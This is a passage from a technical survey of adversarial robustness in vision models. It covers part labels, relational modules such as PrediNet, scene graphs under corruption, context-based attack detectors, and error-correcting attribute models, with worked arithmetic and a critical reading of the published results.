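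The researchers' preferred classifier uses the parts only during training. Small extra layers learn to predict the map of parts from the network's intermediate features at three resolutions, which encourages those features to contain information about parts. After training, the researchers remove the extra layers, leaving an ordinary ResNet-50. They compared it with a two-stage model that still classifies from a map of parts, as Sitawarin and colleagues' model does. All the networks below had adversarial training at 4/255, and the robust accuracies come from AutoAttack on 10,000 images.

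| Use of part labels | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 38.1% | 12.6% |
| Two-stage part model | 67.3% | 38.7% | 13.0% |
| Training only | 67.8% | 39.1% | 13.6% |
| Training only, without the machine-made labels | 65.5% | 33.0% | 9.4% |

Classifying from parts brought no advantage over using the same labels only in training, although the two-stage model had 60.9 million parameters and the ordinary ResNet-50 had 25.6 million. Both gains were also small. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error of an accuracy near 38% is about one point either way, as large as the bigger gain at 4/255, and differences between training runs would add to the uncertainty. The largest gain, from 21.6% to 24.3%, was against ℓ₂-bounded perturbations, a type of attack the networks had not been trained against.

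Part labels did not help reliably. Using only the hand-made labels reduced robust accuracy by five points. Li, Liu and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted to the annotated images. Three other ways of adding the labels during training also left the network less robust than without them. The one-point gain is therefore the best result among several designs.

The gain may be smaller than on Part-ImageNet because part labels add relatively less when a dataset already has more than a million labelled training images, as ImageNet does. The much larger vision transformer described earlier reached 71.0% at the same budget without part labels.

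Li, Liu and colleagues also measured how closely the networks' mistakes on distorted images matched people's, using a score that corrects for chance agreement. Adversarial training raised this score from 0.195 to 0.252, and adding part labels raised it to 0.261. The final network has no separate stage for parts, so neither this improvement nor the added robustness can come from checking at test time whether the parts fit together.

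## Relations between objects as features and as a check

ROCK checked whether the parts of one object, such as a bird's head and torso, were connected. A network can also use relations between separate objects. It can base its decision on these relations, such as whether two objects have the same colour, regardless of which colour it is. Or it can classify each object as usual and use the relations as a check, flagging any object that does not fit its surroundings.

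### Comparing two objects by subtraction

Shanahan, Nikiforou and colleagues (2019), in *An Explicitly Relational Neural Network Architecture*, built a module called PrediNet that describes an image by comparing pairs of objects. A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors and attaches each vector's position. PrediNet then uses 32 "heads", each of which selects two objects by attention and computes a weighted average of the feature vectors for each one, E₁ and E₂. A learned matrix W, which all the heads share, converts each object into 16 numbers, and the head subtracts one set from the other:

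D = E₁W − E₂W

Each number in D is the distance between the two objects on one learned scale. If a scale happened to measure redness, a red cube at 0.9 and a blue ball at 0.2 would differ by 0.7. Two red objects would differ by 0, and so would two blue ones. A later stage that has learned from red shapes that 0 means "same colour" can therefore apply this rule to colours absent from training.

The head also outputs the positions of both objects without subtracting them. Each head produces 20 numbers, so the 32 heads together pass 640 to a small network that gives the answer.

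### Which disturbances cancel

Let a and b be readings of the same property for two objects, such as brightness. If haze adds the same amount c to both, the shift cancels:

(a + c) − (b + c) = a − b

Subtracting one reading from another increases the noise if their errors are independent. If each error has variance σ², the error in the difference has variance 2σ², so it is typically √2, or about 1.4, times that of a single reading. In general, if the two errors have correlation ρ, the variance is 2σ²(1 − ρ), so subtraction reduces the noise only if ρ is above one half. Haze over neighbouring objects may produce a correlation close to 1, while sensor noise at separate pixels produces one close to 0.

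Subtracting one object's features from another's increases the relative error most when the objects are similar. Suppose their brightness values are 0.70 and 0.68, each with a typical error of 0.02. Each value is accurate to about 3%, but the difference is 0.02 with a typical error of 0.028, so the network often cannot determine which object is brighter.

Some invented readings show what happens under other disturbances:

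| Disturbance | First object | Second object | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Haze adds 0.2 to both | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Lower contrast halves both | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| A gamma change squares both | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| A shadow darkens the first by 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Halving or squaring the brightness values changes the size of the difference but not its sign, so one object is still brighter than the other, though no longer by 0.2. The shadow affects only one object and makes the two look equally bright, so "brighter than" no longer holds. Relations between positions can also stay the same when the positions change. If a slight camera movement shifts every object five pixels to the right, "left of" still holds. PrediNet's later stage receives the positions themselves, so it would have to learn to ignore such a shift.

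All this assumes that the disturbance shifts the objects' features by equal amounts. Haze may add nearly the same brightness to every pixel, but in a nonlinear recogniser the features of a dark object can still shift by a different amount from those of a light one.

An attacker also has no reason to choose a shift that cancels. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the pixels of each object can change by the full ε. If that is enough to move either reading by e, the attacker can raise one and lower the other, changing the difference by 2e. Subtraction therefore doubles the worst-case error but multiplies the typical random error by only 1.4.

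### Passing on only similarities

*The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) defines a relational bottleneck as any mechanism that lets only relations pass from perception to the reasoning stage. PrediNet does not quite meet this stricter standard because it also passes on positions.

CoRelNet, one of the three networks they review, is the simplest example. An encoder φ turns each object xᵢ into a vector, and the network computes the inner product of every pair:

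rᵢⱼ = φ(xᵢ) · φ(xⱼ)

Only the table of these similarities reaches the next stage. For pictures of a dog, a cat and the same dog again, with ideal vectors of length 1, the table is

1 0 1
0 1 0
1 0 1

A plane, a car and the same plane give an identical table, so a network that has learned the pattern "ABA" from animals can recognise it in vehicles.

The other two networks apply the restriction differently. The Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN) handles objects one at a time. It compares each new object with those in its memory and uses the similarities to retrieve separate vectors that represent abstract roles. The part that makes the decision receives these vectors but never the objects' features. The Abstractor builds the same separation into a transformer. It also uses different encoders for the two sides of a comparison, which lets it represent one-way relations such as "greater than".

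Similarities do not cancel the same disturbances as differences. A shift c common to both vectors gives

(a + c) · (b + c) = a · b + c · (a + b) + c · c

For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. Adding (1, 1) to both gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose inner product is 4. Even after both are rescaled to length 1, their similarity is 0.8, so haze could make a cat and a dog look like the same thing. Rescaling does remove a change that multiplies both vectors by a common factor. Subtracting the average vector of all the objects in the scene before rescaling could remove the shift as well.

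Independent noise has the opposite effect and makes identical objects look different. Suppose two copies of one object have the same vector of length 1, with 100 components, and each component receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise vector then has a length of about 1, so after rescaling, the similarity of the two copies falls from 1 to about 0.5. The similarity of two unrelated objects stays near 0, so the network could still distinguish identical objects from unrelated ones, but not with a fixed threshold of, say, 0.8.

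### Tests on new shapes and colours

Shanahan and colleagues tested PrediNet on the Relations Game, in which a network decides whether the objects on a three-by-three grid satisfy a given relation. For "same", the image must contain two objects with the same shape, orientation and colour. For "between", the outer two of three objects in a line must match. For "occurs", the object in the top row must also appear in the bottom row, and "xoccurs" also requires the other two objects in the bottom row to differ from each other.

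The training objects were shapes made of five squares, each in a single colour. The table gives accuracy on striped squares in colours absent from training, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers changed only the middle module and kept the same type of network before and after it.

| Task | Two ordinary layers | Relation Network | Multi-head attention | PrediNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 94.0% | 72.9% | 93.7% | 100% |
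| Between | 97.3% | 65.2% | 85.5% | 98.7% |
| Occurs | 87.3% | 62.6% | 80.8% | 96.9% |
| Xoccurs | 80.8% | 54.0% | 53.6% | 95.5% |

The advantage was small on "between", where two ordinary layers did nearly as well, and large on "xoccurs". The Relation Network also compares every pair of feature vectors but did worst on three of the four tasks. Webb and colleagues argue that its general-purpose comparison network lets it rely on details of the training objects. Restricting the comparison to a subtraction or an inner product leaves less room for this.

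In one experiment that Webb and colleagues review, the networks learned patterns such as ABA from only 5 of 100 objects and then had to recognise them in the other 95. Only the ESBN, which has the stricter bottleneck, generalised well; PrediNet did not. The ESBN can learn such patterns from as few as four examples.

These results concern generalisation to new objects in clean images, not robustness to noise or attack. Shanahan and colleagues also found that PrediNet tolerated the removal of random heads much better than the attention network did. The connectionists grouped such damage to the network with noisy input, but this finding does not show how well PrediNet performs on perturbed images.

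### Scene graphs under corruption

The usual relational representation of a photograph is a *scene graph*, which lists objects and the relations between them, such as "man wearing shirt". Most systems learn from Visual Genome, a collection of 108,077 annotated images. The standard version has 150 object types and 50 relation types.

Zhang, Stepputtis and colleagues (2024), in *HiKER-SGG*, altered the test images with the 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C plus sun glare, water drops, wildfire smoke, rain and dust. Their system, also called HiKER-SGG, trains only on clean images. It finds objects with a standard detector, then connects them to a graph of general knowledge, with facts such as "man wears shirt". Information passes back and forth three times between the graph of detected objects and the knowledge graph.

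HiKER-SGG then classifies each object and relation in steps, from a broad category to a narrow one. In glare, it might assign a probability of 0.9 that a region shows an animal and, given that, 0.6 that the animal is a cat. The probability of "cat" is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Zhang and colleagues expect each step to be easier than choosing among all 150 types at once, because a corrupted image may still show that something is an animal when it no longer shows which kind.

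The usual score, mean recall, is the share of annotated examples of each relation type that appear among a system's 50 most confident predictions, averaged over the types so that rare relations count as much as common ones. In the main corruption test, which supplies the correct object labels, HiKER-SGG's score fell from 39.3 on clean images to an average of 32.6 on corrupted ones. The score of EB-Net, an earlier system, fell from 36.7 to 28.6. EB-Net's clean scores match those of HiKER-SGG with its stepwise classification and its correction for common relations removed, so the comparison isolates those two additions fairly well. HiKER-SGG led by 4.0 points on corrupted images, but it already led by 2.6 on clean ones.

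HiKER-SGG scored highest under brightness changes (37.4) and fog (37.3), and lowest under distortion like that of rough glass (28.3) and contrast changes (28.8). This fits the arithmetic above, in which adding to all the readings does less harm than rescaling them. But the agreement may be a coincidence, because the severities are not matched across corruptions and HiKER-SGG does not work by subtraction.

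#### When the objects must be recognised too

A recogniser that is given the correct labels doesn't have to identify the objects, which is the hardest part of its task. If it is told that two boxes contain a man and a shirt, it can predict "wearing" without using the image. *Robo-SGG* (Lv, Fu and colleagues, 2025) also tested systems that had to predict the labels. The table shows mean recall on clean images and its average over all 20 corruptions.

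| System | Labels supplied: clean → corrupted | Labels predicted: clean → corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| MOTIFS | 14.6 → 12.6 | 11.3 → 4.5 |
| VTransE | 14.7 → 12.1 | 12.6 → 4.6 |
| DPL | 25.5 → 24.5 | 17.7 → 7.2 |
| HiKER-SGG | 39.3 → 32.6 | 20.3 → 3.5 |

These systems lost 4% to 18% of their scores on corrupted images when the object labels were supplied, and 59% to 83% when they had to predict the labels. A prediction counts as correct only if the relation and both objects are right, so an error on either object makes it wrong. If DPL's labelling errors were independent of each other and of everything else, its scores would imply that it labelled about 83% of objects correctly on clean images and 54% on corrupted ones. These estimates are rough because wrong labels also make the relation predictions less accurate.

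The figure of 3.5 for HiKER-SGG may be unreliable, because counting its 100 most confident predictions instead of 50 doubles the score on corrupted images to 7.1 but adds only a point on clean images. For another system, VCTree, the published score falls from 5.4 to 5.0 when the count rises to 100. Recall cannot fall when more predictions are counted, so at least one of those scores must be wrong. Still, the contrast between supplied and predicted labels appears in every system and is too large for a few such errors to explain.

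Lv and colleagues propose an addition to existing systems that applies the cancellation described earlier to the whole image. For each feature channel, it subtracts the mean over the image and divides by the standard deviation:

b = (a − μ) / s

If a corruption adds the same amount everywhere in a channel, μ rises by that amount and the shift disappears. Scaling the whole channel by a common factor has no effect either, because s changes in proportion. The method then restores some of the removed information near the centres of the objects and gives the network the coordinates of their boxes. With predicted labels, the method raised DPL's corrupted score from 7.2 to 7.8 and HiKER-SGG's from 3.5 to 3.7. These gains are small compared with losses of 10 to 17 points, so most of the damage probably does not come from shifts or scalings that affect the whole image equally.

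*GraphPilot* (2025) tests only the later stage, using a driving system that is based on a language model and receives a scene graph as an additional input. The researchers deleted objects and relations from the graph and changed some labels, but left the camera images unchanged. When the graph was heavily corrupted, the driving score fell from 44.7 to 41.4. A later stage can therefore tolerate scattered errors in the relations it receives, at least when it also has the images. In the notation y = h(g(x)), the test corrupts the output of g directly, so it does not show how often bad weather would make g produce such errors.

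General-purpose models have similar trouble with relations. In *When Relations Break* (2026), impulse noise, blur, pixelation and stronger colours each worsened GPT-5.1's answers to questions about relations, even at the second level of severity. The study excluded corruptions that distort a scene's geometry, since these could change the correct answer.

### An object that does not fit

A system can use relations between objects to check a classification without basing the classification on them. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) starts from the example of a stop sign that an attacker has altered so that a network reads it as a speed limit sign. Stop signs usually stand near crossings and street names, and speed limit signs usually do not. A detector that has learned this can flag a label that does not match the surroundings.

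Their system, SCEME, works alongside Faster R-CNN, a network that proposes regions of an image that may contain objects and then classifies each region. SCEME proceeds in four steps:

1. It connects every region to every other region and to a summary of the whole scene. The regions exchange information, and learned "gates" control how much each region's features change as a result.
2. It combines each region's original features with the gate values into a *context profile*. The gate values record how the region relates to everything else.
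3. For each class, an autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct the profiles of that class in clean images. It reconstructs familiar profiles well and unfamiliar ones badly.
4. At test time, SCEME selects the autoencoder for the class that Faster R-CNN predicted. If the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, it flags the region.

An altered stop sign still has the profile of a stop sign, but SCEME sends that profile to the autoencoder for speed limit signs, which should reconstruct it badly.

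Li and colleagues tested three kinds of attack: changing an object's label, hiding an object, and making the network report an object that is not there. They used PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes and an average of 2.3 objects per image, and COCO, which has 80 classes and an average of 7.7. On COCO, they trained autoencoders only for the 11 categories with the most examples.

Each score in the table is an area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attacked region has a higher error than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Feature squeezing, which ignores context, simplifies the colours, smooths the image and checks whether the prediction changes.

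| Images | Method | Changed label | Hidden object | False object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | Feature squeezing | 0.724 | 0.620 | 0.597 |
| PASCAL VOC | SCEME, region features only | 0.866 | 0.976 | 0.828 |
| PASCAL VOC | SCEME | 0.938 | 0.981 | 0.869 |
| COCO | Feature squeezing | 0.681 | 0.682 | 0.578 |
| COCO | SCEME, region features only | 0.901 | 0.976 | 0.810 |
| COCO | SCEME | 0.959 | 0.984 | 0.886 |

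SCEME also scored between 0.968 and 0.989 against simulated stickers on objects. The version without the gate values already achieved most of that score, and explicit relations added between 0.005 and 0.076 in the table. An autoencoder for speed limit signs may reconstruct a stop sign badly simply because the two signs look different. Li and colleagues point out that the region features already contain some context, because each neuron in the upper layers receives information from a large part of the image, so the comparison may understate the total value of context.

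The relations helped most when false alarms had to be rare. With a threshold that flagged 0.1% of clean regions, the full system detected 54% of 1,000 attacked stop signs, and the version without gate values detected 33%. With a threshold that flagged 10% of clean regions, they detected 93% and 91%.

### Describing the scene as a sentence

SCEME depends on the internal features of Faster R-CNN, so it needs retraining whenever that network changes. A year later, several of the same researchers removed this dependence in *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021). Their method checks only the final list of objects and their positions, which any object detector can supply.

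The method divides the image into a three-by-three grid and turns each object into a "word" that combines its label with the square containing its centre. PASCAL VOC, with 20 object classes, needs 180 such words, and COCO, with 80, needs 720. The words for each image, ordered by position, form a sentence. A BERT-type language model trains on sentences from correctly labelled images. It learns which objects tend to appear together, and where, by repeatedly predicting hidden words from the rest of the sentence.

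To check a new image, the system hides each word in turn and records the probability the model gives to the object that the detector reported. The lowest of these probabilities is the image's score, and a low enough score triggers the alarm. In one of the paper's examples, an attack made the detector label one of two horses as a dining table. To use invented numbers, the model might give a horse in that place a probability of 0.3 and a dining table 0.001. The image's score would then be at most 0.001.

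Yin and colleagues generated 10,000 attacks of each kind for each dataset, except for hidden objects on PASCAL VOC, which had too few suitable images. The attacks could change every pixel value by up to 10 levels. The table gives the AUC for whole images with Faster R-CNN and with YOLO, a faster detector that classifies the whole image in one pass.

| Images | Object detector | Changed label | Hidden object | False object |
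|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | Faster R-CNN | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| PASCAL VOC | YOLO | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| COCO | YOLO | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

These scores are better evidence for relations than SCEME's, because the language model receives only the objects present and their locations, not the image itself. They exclude images with a single object, where there is no other object to compare it with. SCEME scored 0.93, 0.95 and 0.87 on PASCAL VOC under the same whole-image measure. Its largest advantage was on hidden objects. The language model was weak on these, and on COCO it was barely better than guessing. Yin and colleagues explain that COCO scenes contain many objects, so removing one usually leaves a plausible scene. For example, a street with six cars instead of seven is still plausible, so the check cannot detect the missing car.

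### Plausible attacks and unusual scenes

The same weakness applies to labels. If an attack makes a detector label a bus as a car, the scene still makes sense and the language model does not detect the attack. Yin and colleagues argue that such attacks are less harmful, since a vehicle that mistakes a bus for a car is still unlikely to hit it. That is reasonable for buses, but objects found in the same surroundings, such as red and green traffic lights, can require very different actions.

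A context check also needs the surroundings to be intact. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an attack on a horse changed the context profile of the person next to it, and SCEME flagged the person as well. They report that this was rare. In their tests the attacker altered only one object or one patch of background, so the rest of the scene usually supplied good evidence. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar limitation of LogicDef, a defence that uses rules about relations to work out what an attacked object is. It assumes that the attack covers a single object, that the system knows which one, and that the relations between objects remain correct. Fog or noise over the whole image can break all three assumptions.

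In both studies of context checks, the attacker had full knowledge of the object detector but tried to fool only the detector, so the scores do not measure how the checks perform under an adaptive attack. *ADC* (2021) reports that later attacks took context into account and evaded such checks.

A method that learns what normally appears together should be more likely to raise false alarms on genuine but unusual scenes, such as a sofa on a pavement on moving day or a horse in a kitchen, than on ordinary ones. Neither study measured how often its system flagged unusual scenes of this kind.

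When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose that attackers have altered one sign in 10,000 and that SCEME uses the threshold that flagged 0.1% of clean regions. Among a million signs, it would detect 54 of the 100 altered ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 5% of its alarms would be genuine. That share would probably be lower where unusual scenes are common.

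This use of context also conflicts with one aim of object-centric recognition. Rubinstein and colleagues masked out backgrounds so that a classifier would recognise a polar bear on dirt as easily as one on snow. In a context check, the dirt counts as evidence that the label "polar bear" is wrong. A system could mask the background for classification and still use it to flag suspect labels, but it would then most often flag the photographs that masking was meant to help with.

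## Correcting misread attributes with known combinations

The context checks flag an object that does not fit its surroundings, but they do not identify it. A system that reads several attributes of an object can sometimes correct a misread one if it can compare its readings with the combinations known to occur. The same principle lets a computer repair one wrong digit in the letter codes described earlier, if valid codes differ in at least three places.

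### Distance between classes

The *Hamming distance* between two descriptions is the number of attributes in which they differ. The road signs (red, circle, slash) and (blue, square, arrow) have a distance of 3. If a recogniser misreads the first sign as (blue, circle, slash), the result is at distance 1 from the correct description and distance 2 from the other, so choosing the nearest valid description corrects the error. A second misreading could give (blue, square, slash), which is closer to the wrong sign.

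In general, let d be the smallest distance between valid descriptions of two different classes. Choosing the nearest valid description always corrects up to

r = ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋

misread attributes, where the brackets mean rounding down. A distance of 3 allows one correction and a distance of 5 allows two. A distance of 4 still allows only one, because two errors can land halfway between two classes. If every combination is its own class, d = 1 and no correction is possible.

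### Neural probabilistic circuits

Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, apply this idea to probabilities. They start from an existing design, the neural probabilistic circuit (NPC), which has two parts. A recogniser assigns a probability to each possible value of each attribute. A probabilistic circuit, which is a network of sums and products that represents a joint probability distribution, then supplies the probability of each class y given a combination of attributes a = (a₁, …, a_K). The NPC adds up the results for all combinations:

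P(y | x) = Σₐ P(a₁ | x) · … · P(a_K | x) · P(y | a)

Suppose each attribute of the road signs has only two possible values, and the recogniser gives each correct value a probability of 0.9. An attack on the red sign cuts P(red) to 0.1. The most probable combination is now (blue, circle, slash), at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. This combination never occurred in training, so the circuit's output for it may be poor. If the circuit gives it a 20% chance of being the red sign and an 80% chance of being the blue sign, the combination adds 0.8 × 0.729 ≈ 0.58 to the blue sign's probability, which is enough for the wrong answer.

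Chen and Zhao's robust version, RNPC, uses the same recogniser and circuit but combines their outputs differently. It first lists the valid combinations V_c for each class c, meaning those that are common enough in the data. It then adds the other combinations within r steps of them, which gives the class's neighbourhood N(c). The neighbourhoods cannot overlap, because r is less than half of d. The score for class y is

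S(y) = Σ_c P(a ∈ N(c) | x) · Σ_{a ∈ V_c} P(y | a)

and dividing by the total over all classes turns the scores into probabilities. The circuit now has to judge only valid combinations, and a near miss counts towards the class it is closest to.

After the attack on P(red), the red sign's neighbourhood contains four combinations:

| Combination | Probability after the attack |
|---|---|
| red, circle, slash | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
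| blue, circle, slash | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 |
| red, square, slash | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 |
| red, circle, arrow | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Total | 0.828 |

The total was 0.972 before the attack, so RNPC still chooses the red sign by a wide margin. If the attack lowers two of the correct values to 0.1, the total falls to 0.172 and RNPC chooses the blue sign.

As a side effect, the formula gives more weight to classes with more valid combinations, because the inner sum grows with the number of combinations. If one class has twelve and another has one, the same neighbourhood probability counts about twelve times as much for the first.

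### What the theorems establish

Chen and Zhao measure robustness by total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For an NPC, they prove that a perturbation's effects satisfy

TV(classes) ≤ TV(attribute combinations) ≤ Σₖ TV(attribute k)

The inequality also holds on average over images when each image receives its worst permitted perturbation. Chen and Zhao conclude that the NPC's robustness depends only on its recogniser, and that the circuit is "free for robustness".

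The proof shows that the circuit cannot enlarge a change in the recogniser's output. It requires only that the class probabilities for each combination add up to 1, so a plain lookup table would satisfy the same inequality. The inequality is a probabilistic version of the earlier point that the answer stays the same if the perturbed image gives the same description.

An upper bound limits the possible harm, but that limit may be large. If an attack can shift each of ten attributes by 0.1, the bound is 1, which permits any change. Even a small shift can change the answer, because a total variation of t can reduce the leading class's margin by up to 2t. A margin of 0.1 is therefore safe only if t stays below 0.05. The theorem also does not compare the NPC with an ordinary classifier, whose final classes may be easier or harder to protect than the attributes.

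RNPC has its own bound, the largest relative change in any neighbourhood's probability:

max over c of |1 − P(N(c) | x + δ) / P(N(c) | x)|

In the example, the blue sign's neighbourhood rises from 0.028 to 0.172, about 6.1 times its original value, so the bound is 5.1. Total variation cannot exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative, even though RNPC answers correctly. If the circuit is certain about the two valid combinations, the actual change is 0.144.

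Another theorem compares the two systems. It assumes that the recogniser satisfies differential privacy, which here limits the factor by which a perturbation can change any attribute's probability. Chen and Zhao then bound RNPC's change by a quantity α, and the NPC's change by α/2 times the number of possible combinations. They take the much larger second bound as a sign that RNPC is more robust. However, the same assumption implies that each combination's probability changes by at most α times its original value. These original values sum to 1, so the NPC's total variation is at most α/2. This tighter bound is smaller than RNPC's, so the theorem does not establish which system is more robust.

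The results for the NPC also assume that the attributes are independent given the image, which lets the formula multiply their probabilities. This assumption can fail when the image is ambiguous. If a blurred sign is equally likely to be either of the two signs, each valid combination should have a probability of 0.5 and the other six should have 0. Multiplying the separate probabilities instead gives each of the eight combinations a probability of 0.125.

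An attacker can change several attributes at once, even if the attributes are independent for a given image. A perturbation changes the image, and every factor in the product can change with it.

### How many misreadings RNPC survived

Chen and Zhao tested the idea on four sets of images:

| Images | Attributes | Distance d | Correctable errors r |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Add3 | Three handwritten digits | 3 | 1 |
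| MNIST-Add5 | Five handwritten digits | 5 | 2 |
| CelebA-Syn | Eight facial features | 4 | 1 |
| GTSRB-Sub | Colour, shape, symbol and text of a road sign | 3 | 1 |

In the first two datasets, the task is to add the digits. CelebA-Syn contains synthetic faces in ten groups, each defined by a combination of features such as hair colour and glasses. GTSRB-Sub is part of a collection of German road signs.

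The researchers created these distances by restricting which combinations could occur. MNIST-Add3 uses only 10 of the 1,000 possible three-digit combinations, and MNIST-Add5 uses 10 of 100,000. Ordinary addition has no such redundancy, since 6 + 3 + 7 and 6 + 3 + 8 differ in one digit but have different sums. The full road-sign collection also has a distance of 1, which allows no corrections. Chen and Zhao reached a distance of 3 by selecting some of the signs and merging them into four classes.

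They compared RNPC with the NPC and two *concept bottleneck models*, which predict readable concepts such as "white" and then classify from those concepts. One classified with a linear layer, and the other, DCR, with learned logical rules. All four systems classified at least 98.5% of clean images correctly. The comparison between RNPC and the NPC is well controlled because the two share every trained part. The comparisons with the concept bottleneck models are less well controlled. For example, the NPC has a separate small network for each attribute, while the linear model has one for all its concepts.

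The main attack ran 50 steps of PGD against one attribute at a time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest ℓ∞ budget was 0.11 (about 28/255) for the digits and road signs and 0.05 for the faces. At 0.11 on MNIST-Add5, the recogniser misread the attacked digit almost every time. The NPC's accuracy fell below 40%, while RNPC's stayed above 80%. PGD with an ℓ₂ budget of 11 gave a similar result, with the NPC below 60% and RNPC above 80%.

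Attacking more digits within the same budget lowered the accuracy of every system. RNPC led the best alternative by up to 45 points on MNIST-Add3 with one digit attacked, and by up to 37 points on MNIST-Add5 with two. This lead tended to shrink when the number of attacked digits exceeded r, as the theory predicts. On the synthetic faces, RNPC and the NPC were about equally accurate, and both remained highly accurate under attack. The original way of combining the outputs was apparently adequate for single errors there.

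Chen and Zhao also varied the size of the neighbourhoods on MNIST-Add5 from 0 to 5 steps. Accuracy under attack was highest at the theoretical value of 2. At 5, the neighbourhoods cover every combination, so the output no longer depends on the image. This version is perfectly robust by Chen and Zhao's measure, but its accuracy was 29.9% with or without an attack. A system that always answered 26 would be right about 30% of the time, because three of the ten valid combinations add up to 26.

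### Attributes that fail together

RNPC did no better than the NPC on the road signs, and the advantage of both over the concept bottleneck models shrank as the attack budget grew. The cause appears to be what Chen and Zhao call *attack propagation*. Attacking any one attribute also made the recogniser much less accurate on the others, and with r = 1, two misread attributes are too many to correct.

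This happened even though each attribute had its own network. Chen and Zhao point out that in these images the shape "diamond" always occurs with the colour "white". A network trained to recognise white can therefore rely partly on the diamond shape. A perturbation that disguises the shape then changes the colour reading too.

A large distance between classes makes correction possible, but it also encourages attributes to fail together. Few combinations are valid, so each attribute helps predict the others. In MNIST-Add3, the ten valid combinations differ in every position, so any one digit determines the other two. A network meant to read the first digit could lower its training loss by using the third. Reading all the attributes with a single network would add another risk, because an attacker could disturb the internal features that the attributes share.

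Chen and Zhao reduced the propagation with adversarial training in which each attack targeted a randomly chosen attribute. Attacks on one road-sign attribute then did much less damage to the others, and both the NPC and RNPC became more robust. Both models outperformed the concept bottleneck models at every attack budget, but Chen and Zhao do not say whether those models received the same training.

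For data with too small a distance, they mention a simple remedy, which is to repeat an attribute in the description. Repeating the second attribute of (0, 0) and (0, 1) gives (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), which raises the distance from 1 to 2. A third copy would raise it to 3 and in theory make it possible to correct one misread attribute. But if the original attribute is misread, every copy is wrong too, as with the redundant symbols discussed earlier. New attributes that depend on different evidence in the image would help more, though someone would have to label them.

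### An attack on the final class

None of Chen and Zhao's attacks targeted RNPC's final answer. The attacks had full access to the recogniser, but they maximised the average loss on the chosen attributes:

(1/m) Σ L(attribute k), over the m attacked attributes

The usual cross-entropy loss is a poor guide to changing the class. Cutting the probability of an attribute's correct value from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the loss by 4.6, as much as cutting another attribute's from 1 to 0.01. The first change hardly matters because that attribute is already misread, while the second may add the error that makes the correction fail. The loss also rises whichever wrong value an attribute moves towards. To make RNPC choose a particular sum, an attacker would instead push several digits towards the same valid combination.

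Such an attack should be straightforward, because RNPC's output is a sum of products of the recogniser's probabilities, and PGD can follow its gradient back to the pixels. Until someone runs this test, RNPC's accuracy above 80% is known to hold only against attackers who try to falsify attributes. It may be lower against attackers who try to change the answer.

Other work on concept bottleneck models gives mixed results. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) describes an attack using APGD-CE, an automatically tuned version of PGD, through a whole system that includes the generator that produced its images. The concept bottleneck model was more robust than a standard classifier when the attack changed the generator's internal code for the image, but less robust when it changed the concepts. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) reports that standard concept bottleneck models are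 highly vulnerable to changes in their concept layer. Someone who can only alter an image cannot directly set the generator's code or the concept values, so these results do not measure how well such a model withstands changes to pixels.

### Earlier systems with many detectors

Earlier systems used attributes to correct an ordinary classifier instead of replacing it. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) introduced KEMLP, in which a main network classifies a road sign and weaker models detect shapes and contents. *Permissive* rules infer a sign from a detector's output, as when the word "STOP" implies a stop sign. *Preventive* rules specify attributes a sign must have, such as an octagonal shape for a stop sign. Each rule has a weight, as in a Markov logic network, and the system chooses the most probable answer.

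Gürel and colleagues prove that accuracy approaches 100% as the number of detectors grows. In their simplest case, the main network is always right on clean images and always wrong on attacked ones. There are n detectors of each kind, which supply correct evidence with probability p and false evidence with probability q, where p is greater than q. Accuracy is then at least

1 − exp(−2n(p − q)²)

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, this is 97.3% for n = 5 and 99.9% for n = 10. The proof requires the detectors' errors to be independent given the true class, on both clean and attacked images. If one perturbation makes all the detectors fail on the same 20% of images, adding detectors leaves accuracy at about 80%.

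KEMLP raised accuracy on photographs of physically altered stop signs from 5% to 87.5%. When the main network was adversarially trained with a budget of 8/255, KEMLP raised accuracy from 37.5% to 90%. Under ℓ∞ attacks on 12 types of sign, KEMLP with the ordinary main network raised accuracy from 43.1% to 71.8% at 8/255 and from 3.6% to 26.1% at 32/255. It lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points.

However, the white-box attacks targeted only the main network, so the other detectors faced perturbations computed to fool a different model. Some black-box tests attacked a network trained to imitate the whole system. These test the combined answer better, but perturbations that fool the imitation may not fool the original.

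#### Guarantees that do not depend on the attack

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CARE*, avoided the independence assumption by using *randomised smoothing*. This method adds Gaussian noise to an image many times, runs the whole system on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Let p₁ be the probability of that answer, p₂ the probability of the runner-up, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. No perturbation can change the smoothed answer if its ℓ₂ norm is below

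R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

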